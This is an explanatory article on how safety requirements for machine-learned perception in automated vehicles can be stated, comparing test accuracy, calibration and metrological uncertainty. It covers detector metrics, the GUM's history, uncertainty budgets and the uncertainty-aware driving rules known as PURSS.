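# Accuracy and uncertainty as performance measures for safety-critical perception

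## What perception components output and how they are scored

A perception component infers the state of a system's surroundings from sensor data. In an automated car, it turns camera images, radar returns or laser scans into statements such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", which the planning software acts on. The component usually contains a model that learned its task from labelled examples. Nobody wrote down the rules it uses to recognise a pedestrian, so engineers cannot inspect them for mistakes. Instead, they run the model on examples and count how often it is wrong. Where a wrong output can lead to a crash, the component must also meet a safety requirement on its performance, and researchers disagree about which quantity that requirement should limit.

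### Classes, boxes and matches

An image classifier, the simplest case, takes one image and returns one class from a fixed list ("pedestrian", "cyclist", "car"), along with a confidence score between 0 and 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence as the probability that the class is correct. Typically, the network computes a raw value for every class, a function called softmax turns these values into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of these numbers is the confidence. To score a classifier, people label a set of images that were not used in training. These labels serve as the ground truth, and test accuracy is the share of images for which the returned class matches the label.

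An object detector also has to find how many objects there are and where they are. For each object, it returns a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. Three-dimensional detectors return more. The detector in *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) gives each object's centre, size, heading and velocity, with a variance for each centre coordinate and box dimension.

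Test accuracy does not carry over to detectors, because it counts correct silence as well as correct detections. An image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent, and *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) accordingly treats the "true negative" as a notion that loses its relevance here. Evaluators match boxes instead. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

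IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Suppose a labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the left. The two share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Under the common threshold of 0.5, this is a correct detection. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) chose 0.7 for a detector that finds runways during landing, arguing that a safety-critical task needs tighter localisation. Under their threshold, the same box counts as both a false alarm and a missed object. Beemelmanns and colleagues use distance instead of overlap, and accept a detection if its centre lies within 2 metres of the labelled one.

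*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) sets out the matching procedure step by step. The evaluator discards every box whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and sorts the rest from the highest confidence down. Each box then goes to the labelled object with which it has the greatest IoU, provided that this reaches 0.5, and counts as a true positive (TP). Any further box on the same object is a false positive (FP), and so is a box that reaches 0.5 with no object at all. Labelled objects that end up without a box are false negatives (FN). From these counts follow the standard scores:

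precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

If 100 labelled pedestrians draw 120 boxes and 90 of those match, precision is 75%, recall is 90% and the miss rate is 10%.

These figures apply to one confidence threshold. A higher threshold removes false alarms but also some true detections. Dario and colleagues chose 0.695 because it gave the best compromise between precision and recall. Researchers who compare detectors often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting mean average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds for each class and then averages over the classes. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) calls it the most common metric. But a car runs at a particular threshold, so an average over thresholds it never uses is of little use to its passengers. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*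 (2026) cites Oksuz and colleagues, who also argue that a deployed detector must be judged at its operating threshold.

Another problem with plain counts is that they weigh every miss equally. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the vehicle. Most researchers compare pedestrian detectors on a test subset that selects people by their height in pixels and the visible share of their bodies, which can exclude somebody standing right ahead of the car. Feifel and colleagues therefore count misses separately in the foreground, which they define as closer than about 22 metres, the distance an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h under their assumptions about friction and processing time.

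### From an unacceptable crash to a demand on perception

A safety analysis has to settle which misses matter before anybody trains a model. Engineers begin with the events that the vehicle must not cause, such as striking a pedestrian on a crossing, and judge the risk of each. According to ISO (2022), this hazard analysis and risk assessment determines the vehicle-level hazards and their safety goals. A model can miss the pedestrian even when the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers such cases and aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or performance. The engineers then work backwards from each hazard to the wrong outputs that could cause it in the situations that the vehicle can meet. Those situations are limited by the operational design domain, meaning the conditions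 under which a system is designed to operate. For the runway detector, it includes clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a runway in full view. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) describe the result as a list of the facts that the component must establish and how well it must establish them in each driving situation. Regulators also ask for the result of such reasoning. The United Nations rules for fully driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

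### Three things called uncertainty

"How well" is where the word uncertainty enters, and people use it for at least three different things.

*Output uncertainty* applies to a single output. A classifier that returns "pedestrian" with confidence 0.95 leaves 0.05 for everything else. The number may come from the network itself or from a method around it, such as running several networks on the same image and measuring how much they disagree. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, describe such methods as a model's self-assessment, and give as a typical requirement that a medical system should not segment a scan unless it is 99.5% certain of the result. They also call measures of the quality of these estimates "orthogonal" to performance measures, since a model can be right often but poor at signalling when it is wrong, or the reverse.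 *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit uncertainty for the areas outside their predictions, so a pedestrian the detector misses has no box and no score that could signal the miss.

*Estimation uncertainty* belongs to a measured error rate and to no single output. A classifier that is right on 950 of 1,000 test images has a measured accuracy of 95%, but another 1,000 images of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval reaches about 1.4 percentage points to either side. More images narrow it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out how many are enough for a component that detects no-entry signs in front of a taxiing aircraft. If ε is the largest tolerable gap between the measured and the true error rate, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger gap, then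 a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires a number of images

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, Pai arrives at 26,393 images. The images must be independent and come from a distribution that represents actual use. The formula does not help with the second condition.

Czarnecki and Salay use the term *perceptual uncertainty* for the limits on what is known about the true state of the world when a perception component is in operation. They take the idea from metrology, where measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity. For a pedestrian at the kerb, it would be a probability distribution over the possible states ("standing still", "about to walk") given everything known about the perception set-up. Test accuracy is one observable quantity that can be used to estimate it, but Czarnecki and Salay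 want the estimate to include other influences too, such as disagreement between image labellers, situations missing from the test set, and slight sensor misalignment on the actual car.

The three can change independently. Testing on a million daylight images makes the estimation uncertainty tiny but doesn't show how the component behaves at night. Output uncertainty can improve while perception gets worse. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street scenes, in which adjusting the confidence scores brought them closer to the quality of the detections, although fog still degraded the detector's localisation.

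Much of the disagreement about safety requirements comes from mixing these meanings. "Specify the uncertainty" could be a demand for reliable confidence scores, for an interval around a measured miss rate, or for a judgement on everything that might make the component wrong on the road. An objection to one demand may not apply to the others. For example, neural networks often give poor confidence scores, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on those scores directly, but much less of a problem for Czarnecki and Salay, who list the model's own uncertainty as one of seven influences. Defenders of error rates would not address Czarnecki and Salay's concern by computing a narrower interval, because that concern is about roads that the test images do not represent.

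### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Output uncertainty has a standard of correctness of its own. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: outputs given 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Calibration is easily mistaken for more than it is, as an invented example shows. Two classifiers, A and B, each label the same 1,000 images.

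| Classifier | Confidence given | Images | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| B | 0.99 | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| B | 0.59 | 100 | 59 | 41 |

Both have a test accuracy of 95%, and both are calibrated, since in every row the share of right answers equals the confidence. Both would therefore meet a requirement of "95% accuracy and good calibration". If the system rejects every output with a confidence below 0.9, it discards B's 100 low-confidence outputs and keeps 900, of which 9 are wrong, an error rate of 1%. It keeps all of A's outputs, so A's error rate stays at 5%. No other threshold would help, because A gives every image the same confidence and any threshold would reject all of its outputs or none.

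The property that B has and A lacks is called sharpness. *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) describes a confidence measure like A's, which always returns the average accuracy, as perfectly calibrated but useless in practice. It also gives a formula in which the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 for a right output, 0 for a wrong one) equals the variance of correctness, minus sharpness, plus calibration error. For both classifiers, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the calibration error is zero. A's sharpness is also zero, so its mean squared gap is 0.0475, while B's sharpness of 0.0144 reduces its gap to 0.0331. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) makes the underlying point that calibrated scores can be used to predict how many events will occur, but calibration doesn't show which ones. A's scores correctly predict 50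 errors in 1,000 images but don't indicate which images have them.

B's advantage depends on rejecting 100 outputs, 59 of which were right. The car still needs information about those 100 images, and Guo and colleagues suggest that it should then rely more on its other sensors. The 9 remaining errors all have a confidence of 0.99, the same as the correct outputs around them, so a stricter threshold cannot separate them. The 1% error rate is an estimate from 900 images, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.9%. If the test set had no images from foggy roads, the table also gives no information about performance on them. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes the related point that good calibration helps detectors that have to raise an alarm but does not guarantee any particular miss rate.

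There are three positions on what the safety requirement should limit. Czarnecki and Salay would have it limit perceptual uncertainty, with test accuracy as one piece of evidence among several. Pai and others derive an acceptable error rate from the hazard, which for the sign detector is a miss in at most one image in ten. In the third position, the requirement still limits error rates, but each measured rate must be reported with its uncertainty.

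## Why measurement practice replaced accuracy with uncertainty

In metrology, the science of measurement from which Czarnecki and Salay take their idea, a laboratory reports how uncertain a result is and gives no figure for its accuracy. This practice began for a practical reason, which was that laboratories in different countries had no common way to state how good a result was. The argument about true values, which now gets most of the attention, came with the solution to this problem.

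### Separate rules for random and systematic error

A laser distance meter pointed at a wall gives a slightly different reading each time. Metrologists traditionally called this scatter random error, and averaging many readings reduces it. The meter may also read 5 mm too long every time. Averaging cannot remove that offset, which they called systematic error. Under the older methods, laboratories treated the two as different in kind. They combined the errors of each kind by a separate rule and reported two figures, or merged the two by another rule when a customer wanted one. Three articles by Eisenhart, Ku and Collé of the US National Bureau of Standards, written between 1968 and 1980, date from this period, and the title of Ku's article lists imprecision and systematic error separately.

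Laboratories also often stated a deliberately large uncertainty so that it would never be too small, according to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current edition of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). It comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations maintain the field's common documents.

JCGM rejects both understating and overstating uncertainty. Too small a figure can lead people to trust a result more than they should, while users given too large a figure may buy needlessly expensive instruments or throw away good products. Overstatements also compound. If three laboratories in a chain each double the uncertainty before passing it on, the first one's contribution reaches the last user eight times too large. Anyone who wants a safety margin can still multiply the uncertainty by a factor,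 provided they first estimate the uncertainty realistically and state the factor.

Whether an effect is called "random" or "systematic" depends on who uses the number. A laboratory might determine the meter's offset by averaging twenty readings of a known length. Scatter in the readings leaves this average slightly wrong, which is a random effect for the laboratory. Everyone who later corrects a reading subtracts the same slightly wrong offset, so for them the effect is systematic. Under separate rules for the two kinds of effect, the laboratory and these later users would have to treat the same uncertainty differently.

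### The recommendation of 1980

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to find a common approach. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Of the 21 that had answered by early 1979, almost all wanted an agreed procedure but disagreed on which one. In 1980, experts from 11 national laboratories met and wrote a short recommendation, INC-1. NIST's *Uncertainty of Measurement Results* gives the English text.

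Under INC-1, a laboratory sorts the components of uncertainty by the method it used to evaluate them. Type A evaluation is statistical analysis of repeated observations, and Type B is any other method, such as using a manufacturer's specification, a certificate or experience with similar instruments. The laboratory expresses components of both types as standard deviations and combines them in the same way. Its detailed report lists each component and the method used to evaluate it. The recommendation also advises against the term "systematic uncertainty" as misleading.

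The CIPM endorsed the proposals in October 1981 (*Expression des incertitudes expérimentales*, 1981) and again in 1986. Because INC-1 was only an outline, the CIPM also asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for a detailed guide. That guide, the GUM, appeared in 1993. ISO reissued it with corrections in 1995, and JCGM made only minor changes in 2008. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already adopted the approach as policy in October 1992.

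### Why accuracy has no number

The GUM also contains an argument about what a laboratory can know. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The error of a result is the result minus the true value of the measured quantity.
2. Only a perfect measurement would give the true value, and no measurement is perfect.
3. So nobody knows the error of a result exactly.
4. Measurement accuracy is the closeness of a result to the true value, so it has no exact number either. JCGM call it "a qualitative concept".
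5. The scatter of the readings is available, and so is knowledge about the instrument and the conditions. From these a metrologist can estimate the measurement uncertainty, the spread of values that could reasonably belong to the quantity.

The step from 3 to 4 seems to need a further reason, because laboratories report lengths without knowing them exactly and could report an estimated error in the same way. The reason is that a laboratory corrects for any error it can estimate. If the meter reads 5 mm too long, the laboratory subtracts 5 mm. After it has made every correction it knows of, its best estimate of the remaining error is zero, whether it is using a carpenter's tape or a national standard. Reporting that estimate would not help anyone tell a good measurement from a poor one, but reporting the spread does, because the spread is much wider for the tape.

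Another difficulty with the true value is that a quantity may have more than one. JCGM give the example of the thickness of a sheet of material. The sheet is slightly thicker in some places than in others, so unless the place is specified, several values fit the description. The remedy is to define the quantity more fully, but only as fully as the purpose requires. Measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires specifying its temperature and the air pressure, but neither matters when measuring to the nearest millimetre. "The distance to the pedestrian" has the same problem until somebody decides whether to measure to the leading foot or the middle of the body.

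Uncertainty in this sense depends on what the laboratory knows. If the meter overestimates distances to dark surfaces and nobody has noticed, this effect contributes to the error of a result but not to its stated uncertainty. The JCGM therefore warns that a small uncertainty does not guarantee a small error.

### A budget for one distance

An uncertainty budget lists the components of uncertainty and their sizes. In an invented example, a technician uses the laser meter to take ten readings of the distance to a target board. Their mean is 20,012 mm and their standard deviation is 4 mm. According to the calibration certificate, the meter reads 5 mm too long, give or take 3 mm. (In metrology, calibration means comparing an instrument with a standard and is unrelated to confidence scores.) The display shows whole millimetres.

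The technician first corrects the known bias, which gives 20,007 mm. The scatter then gets a Type A evaluation. For n independent readings with standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of the mean is

u = s / √n = 4 / √10 = 1.26 mm

The correction needs a Type B evaluation, since the ten readings contain no information about it. The technician knows only that the offset lies within 3 mm of the stated value, and has no reason to favour any part of that range. JCGM recommend treating all values in such a range as equally probable. The standard deviation of this flat distribution is its half-width a divided by √3, so

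u = a / √3 = 3 / √3 = 1.73 mm

The same reasoning applies to the display. A reading of 20,012 mm could represent any value from 20,011.5 mm to 20,012.5 mm, a range with a half-width of 0.5 mm.

| Component | Evaluation | What the technician knows | Standard uncertainty | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the readings | Type A | Ten readings, standard deviation 4 mm | 1.26 mm | 1.60 mm² |
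| Correction of the offset | Type B | Within 3 mm | 1.73 mm | 3.00 mm² |
| Resolution of the display | Type B | Steps of 1 mm | 0.29 mm | 0.08 mm² |
| Combined | | | 2.16 mm | 4.68 mm² |

To combine them, the technician adds the squares and takes the square root. The general rule, for a result y that depends on inputs x₁ to x_N through a function f, is

u_c²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ)

where each derivative measures how strongly the result responds to that input. Here the inputs simply add up, so every derivative is 1. The combined standard uncertainty is 2.16 mm. For an interval that contains most of the plausible values, the technician multiplies it by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3. With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 4.3 mm, and the report reads "20,007 mm ± 4.3 mm, k = 2". If the distribution is close to normal, the interval covers about 95% of it.

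The budget also shows which improvements would help most. Taking a thousand readings instead of ten would cut the scatter component to 0.13 mm, but the combined uncertainty would only fall to 1.76 mm, because the uncertainty about the correction would not change. A better calibration that fixed the offset to within 1 mm would reduce the combined uncertainty to 1.42 mm with the original ten readings.

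A Type B figure from a good certificate can be more reliable than a Type A figure from repeated readings, because a standard deviation based on a limited number of readings is itself uncertain. By JCGM's calculation, its relative uncertainty is 24% with ten readings and still 10% with fifty.

The rule also assumes that the components are independent. If the technician measures two distances with the same meter, the offset is wrong by the same amount in both, so the two errors add up in full when the distances are added and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A budget should also count each effect only once. Rounding to whole millimetres already contributes a little to the scatter of the ten readings, so a strict reader could remove the resolution from the table. Here, that would only reduce the total from 2.16 mm to 2.14 mm.

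### Where accuracy and error are still in use

Metrologists still use the term "accuracy". In the GUM, JCGM write of the "required accuracy" of a measurement, and manufacturers put numbers on it. In one of JCGM's examples, the specification of a digital voltmeter gives its accuracy as 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range, which comes to 15 microvolts for a reading of about 0.93 volts on the 1-volt range. JCGM treat the 15 microvolts as the half-width of a flat distribution, divide by √3 to get a standard uncertainty of 8.7 microvolts, and enter this in the uncertainty budget next to the scatter of the readings.

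ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, uses "accuracy" to cover both trueness and precision. Trueness is the closeness of the average of many results to an accepted reference value, and laboratories express a lack of it as a bias. Precision is the closeness of the results to one another, which they express as a standard deviation. Giving these properties numbers does not contradict the GUM, because the standard replaces the unknowable true value with an agreed reference value. It also uses many results to characterise a measurement method, whereas a GUM uncertainty belongs to a single result. The JCGM notes that measurement uncertainty may not fully apply when the aim is to determine the precision of a test method. A classifier's test accuracy resembles the ISO quantities more than anything in the GUM, because it also describes a method over many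 cases, scored against agreed labels.

Legal metrology, which covers instruments regulated by law, such as shop scales and fuel pumps, still uses error. Written standards set maximum permissible errors for these instruments, and accuracy classes group the instruments by how strict the limits are. Suppose a scale may be wrong by at most 5 g. An inspector puts a 1,000 g test weight on it, and it shows 1,003 g. The error is 3 g, so the scale passes. The inspector can state this error because the uncertainty about the test weight's mass is tiny compared with 5 g. JCGM accept this reasoning and say that such a test may be viewed as determining the device's error.

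Error is therefore unknowable only in the sense that nobody knows it exactly. Where a much better reference exists, people know it well enough to act on. Whether test labels for a perception component are such a reference depends on how good the labels are. The two approaches also work together. A user who knows only that the scale passed can treat its error as equally likely to be anywhere within 5 g either way, which gives a standard uncertainty of 5/√3 = 2.9 g for the next object weighed. The GUM removed only the figure for the accuracy of an individual result when no better reference is available.

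### The dispute over true value

Some metrologists objected to treating all components the same way. In their view, probability is the relative frequency of an event that can recur many times under the same conditions. The offset of a particular meter is one fixed number, so it has no frequency distribution, and the 1.73 mm in the budget is not the same kind of quantity as the 1.26 mm. JCGM reply that probability can also express a degree of belief. Someone who is equally willing to bet for an event and against it believes in it to degree 0.5, whether or not the event can recur. On this reading, the offset has a distribution because the laboratory's knowledge of it is limited.

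The reply justifies the addition but changes what the total means. The interval of ± 4.3 mm no longer means that 95 out of 100 such intervals will contain the distance, because part of its width expresses what the laboratory believes about the meter. If that belief is wrong and the offset is really 12 mm, more readings from the same meter will not reveal the error, and somebody has to measure the distance in another way. For this reason, JCGM recommends comparing different methods and laboratories, and revising the measurement model when independent results show that it is incomplete.

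Another objection is that JCGM's approach still seems to need a true value. JCGM claim that the approach "makes any mention of error entirely unnecessary", since it uses only the estimated value and its estimated variability. But they also warn that effects may be overlooked. The estimated variability leaves out any effect that nobody has recognised, so a warning that the result may still be wrong must refer to something else, most obviously the result's distance from the true value.

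Defenders of true value have the stronger case on what makes a result wrong. One could answer on JCGM's behalf that a result was wrong if people who knew more, from a later and better measurement, would no longer attribute that value to the quantity. But this answer has to explain why the later measurement is better, and the natural explanation is that it comes closer to the truth. Winning this point still doesn't let the defenders put a number on accuracy, because a distance can have a true value without anybody being able to state how far a result is from it.

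The choice makes no difference to the calculation. A metrologist who believes in true values can read the budget as describing the spread of possible errors, while JCGM would read it as describing the spread of possible values. The true value is one fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number from every value in a distribution moves the distribution without changing its width. The standard deviations are therefore identical, as JCGM point out, as long as both sides allow probabilities for fixed effects. JCGM avoided the word "true" mainly because they thought it redundant, since the true value of a quantity is its value.

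The official wording has since moved towards the defenders of true value. The new introduction to JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM, 2023) describes measurement as producing an estimate of the true value, and uncertainty as "the doubt about the true value" that remains after measurement.

### The guide and its revision in 2026

A similar definition has divided the two JCGM working groups, one of which maintains the GUM and the other the International Vocabulary of Metrology. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January meeting, records the dispute. The proposal for the vocabulary's fourth edition was to define measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a quantity's value after a measurement. The existing definition describes uncertainty as a parameter that characterises a dispersion, and the vocabulary group was concerned about replacing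 a mathematical entity with a non-mathematical one. About 900 people attended a webinar on the question in July 2025. Of the roughly 450 who gave an opinion, two thirds favoured the new definition, but half also said they needed more justification to form an opinion. The vocabulary group kept the old definition in its next draft, and some of its members published their concerns in the journal *Metrologia*. The ballot on the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, opened on 21 April 2026.

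The old definition has an advantage for anyone who writes requirements. An engineer can require an expanded uncertainty below 5 mm, but can limit a doubt only after choosing how to express it. JCGM lists the usual choices: a standard uncertainty, an expanded uncertainty with its coverage factor, an interval with a stated probability, or a probability distribution.

Since 2017 the name GUM has covered all the working group's documents, including the 1995 text. A part from 2008 describes a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for every input from its distribution, calculates the result each time, and takes the uncertainty from the spread of the results. JCGM treats this method as the standard for checking the simpler formula, which can fail when the result does not depend linearly on its inputs. An amendment to the 1995 text on this problem went into final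 circulation in December 2025. Other parts cover measuring several quantities together (2011) and building measurement models (2020). According to the minutes, a part with worked examples was due by July 2026. The ballot on its draft, ISO/IEC's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, opened in March.

JCGM's main guide expressly leaves open how to use an uncertainty, for example to decide whether a course of action is safe. The 2012 part, which matters most for safety requirements, covers one such use, comparing a measured value with a specified limit. When the value is close to the limit, uncertainty can lead to accepting an item that violates the limit or rejecting one that meets it. JCGM call the chance of the first mistake the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. Moving the point of acceptance further inside the limit lowers the consumer's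 risk but raises the producer's. The people who set the requirement have to choose the balance, because the uncertainty alone does not determine it.

All of these parts deal mainly with quantities that have a magnitude, such as a distance. The draft vocabulary also covers nominal properties more fully. These properties, such as an object's class, have no magnitude. The GUM working group held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025. According to the JCGM, the workshop concluded, among other things, that uncertainty is relevant to classification by AI systems and that metrology and AI still need a shared terminology.

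## The case for specifying perception by its uncertainty

Czarnecki and Salay propose extending the GUM's practice from physical quantities to every perception task. A component that reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead has measured a distance, and in their view the label "pedestrian" is also a measurement result. Nobody in the moving car can compare either result with the truth, so engineers should, as a laboratory does, identify the sources of uncertainty, estimate their effect and keep the total within a limit, which here comes from the hazard analysis.

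### Why a test score is not enough

Suppose a town buys a driverless shuttle whose detector missed 2% of the pedestrians in its test images, all taken on summer days. The detector meets a requirement of "at most 2% missed on the test set", and would still meet it in January even if it misses more pedestrians because they wear hoods and snow sticks to the camera. More summer images would not help, just as a thousand readings would not have removed the laser meter's uncertain offset. But if the requirement limits the uncertainty about pedestrians on the shuttle's actual route, that uncertainty includes the effect of having no winter images. The engineers then have to estimate that effect, collect winter images or keep the shuttle in the depot when it snows.

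The usual aim in system safety is to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Czarnecki and Salay also want to reduce uncertainty about whether the system will behave safely in all relevant situations, which they treat as a separate aim. Risk can be low while this uncertainty remains high, since the shuttle might be perfectly safe in snow without anyone having good reason to believe it.

### The perception triangle

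Czarnecki and Salay draw perception as a triangle whose corners are the real-world situation, the sensor data and a concept. The concept defines what the car needs to know. For pedestrians, it covers people on the road who are neither riding nor sitting in a vehicle, along with their pose, size, motion and activity. The side from the concept to the situation is the concept's meaning, which determines who counts as a pedestrian. Perception goes from the situation to the concept in two steps. First, light and radar echoes carry information from the person to the sensors, and then an algorithm interprets the data.

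Suppose a pedestrian in view of the camera and radar is standing still. The perception algorithm may return one state, such as "walking at 0.1 m/s", or a probability for each candidate state. If it returns only one state, engineers can still estimate its uncertainty from other knowledge, such as how often similar outputs were wrong in tests. In both cases, the probabilities are degrees of belief, as in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM).

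Machine learning needs two such triangles. During development, people choose example situations, record them, label the recordings and train a model on the labelled recordings. In operation, the model interprets data from whatever situations arise.

A safety requirement then has two parts. The concept part lists the states to perceive and the features that could make them harder to perceive in the operational design domain, such as poor light, unusual clothing or dense crowds. The performance part gives a detection range, a bound on uncertainty and a time limit for each scenario. In a hypothetical requirement for a 30 km/h street in daylight, the component might have 0.3 seconds to establish whether a person up to 40 metres away is standing or walking, with a probability of error no higher than a stated limit. The numbers could differ at night. Some facts need no safety bound. Czarnecki and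 Salay give the example of slight road roughness, which affects only comfort, whereas a big pothole is relevant to safety.

### The seven factors

To meet such a requirement, engineers have to find out where the uncertainty comes from. Czarnecki and Salay name seven factors.

*Conceptual uncertainty* is vagueness in the definition of a class, such as whether somebody pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. If developers disagree about this, they will collect different examples, and the labels will be inconsistent. Experts can review the definition, or developers can give the same images to several labellers and count the disagreements.

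*Scenario coverage* is the degree to which the training and test situations cover the concept and the operational design domain. If labellers also record features such as clothing and occlusion, developers can count how many images show, say, a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk. These counts cover only features that somebody thought of, and Czarnecki and Salay consider extensive field testing necessary to discover the rest.

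*Situation uncertainty* arises when the scene itself does not reveal enough. A pedestrian 80 metres away behind a parked van may be standing or walking, and even a perfect model could not determine which. Distance, occlusion, illumination and clutter can serve as measures of it. In the 2019 slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki suggests comparing these measures with test accuracy and the network's own uncertainty to determine how much coverage is sufficient.

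*Sensor properties* such as range, resolution, noise and placement limit the information further. Engineers can vary one property at a time and record how the trained model's results change. *Labelling uncertainty* covers disagreement between labellers and mistakes. Engineers can estimate it by having the same images labelled more than once.

*Model uncertainty* concerns what the model has learned and what it will therefore do in operation. One way to measure it is to run several versions of a network on the same image. Czarnecki's slides use the formula

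mutual information = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where p is the probability that each version gives and H is entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no question, H is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. Suppose that two versions both give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, both terms equal 1 bit, and the difference is zero. The versions agree that the image is ambiguous, which points to the situation. If one version gives 1 and the other gives 0, the average is still 0.5, but each version's own entropy is zero. The difference is now 1 bit. This points to the model, which more training data might improve.

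*Operational domain uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the roads and sensors in operation match those in training. Czarnecki and Salay suggest training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so the frequency of poor reconstructions on the road is one measure of this uncertainty. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes how to calculate another measure, the statistical distance between a batch of new images and the training data, and how to convert it into an expected error rate with a curve fitted to deliberately corrupted images. The values were between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs, the kind of image the model was for, and between 0.88 and 1.00 for photographs of house numbers.

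House numbers are an easy test because they do not look much like traffic signs. In a harder comparison, a person detector's values were at most 0.15 on images from its own dataset and about 0.44 on street scenes from another. The method distinguished the two datasets, but Fraunhofer IESE do not give the detector's real error rate on the street scenes, so the accuracy of the 0.44 estimate is unconfirmed. In his 2019 slides, Czarnecki considered detection of unfamiliar inputs still far from useful in practice.

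### Driving rules for an uncertain world

The position paper leaves open what a car should do with an uncertain perception. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, in *PURSS*, a paper from 2020, answer this by way of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. The rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum distance

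d = v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / (2b) − v_L² / (2c)

where v_F is the speed of the following car, ρ its reaction time, a its greatest acceleration during that time and b the braking it can certainly achieve. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, with speed v_L and hardest possible braking c. As Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out, the rule needs correct measurements as inputs.

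PURSS replaces every perceived value with a set of credible values. The designer chooses a level β, the probability that the true state of the world lies in the set. A speed becomes an interval, an activity becomes a list of possible activities, and a class becomes a broader class that includes all the candidates. The car may then take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. In Salay and colleagues' example, the estimated speed of the car in front is 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the interval is 29 to 31 m/s for β = 68% and 28 to 32 m/s for β = 95%.

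The effect on distance depends on the other inputs. For a following car that also drives at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the minimum distance would be 39.1 metres if the front car's speed were exactly 30 m/s. A slower front car stops in a shorter distance, so PURSS must use the lower end of the interval, which gives 42.8 metres at 68% and 46.3 metres at 95%. Reducing the chance that the front car is slower than assumed to one in a billion means extending the interval down about six standard deviations, which increases the distance to 59.3 metres.

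Salay and colleagues claim that increasing β makes the car as safe as anyone wants but slows its progress. The claim depends on the stated uncertainty being right, and they say that a model's own uncertainty is usable only if it is calibrated. This condition becomes very hard to meet at high levels of β. The 59.3-metre figure depends on the distribution being normal even six standard deviations from the mean, where a test set of ordinary size contains no data.

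Czarnecki's slides derive two numerical requirements from PURSS:

| What the component must establish | Tolerance | Level α | Share of operating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something obstructs the lane | Distance ± 5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| Whether the obstruction is static or a vehicle | Distance ± 25 cm, speed ± 0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90% |

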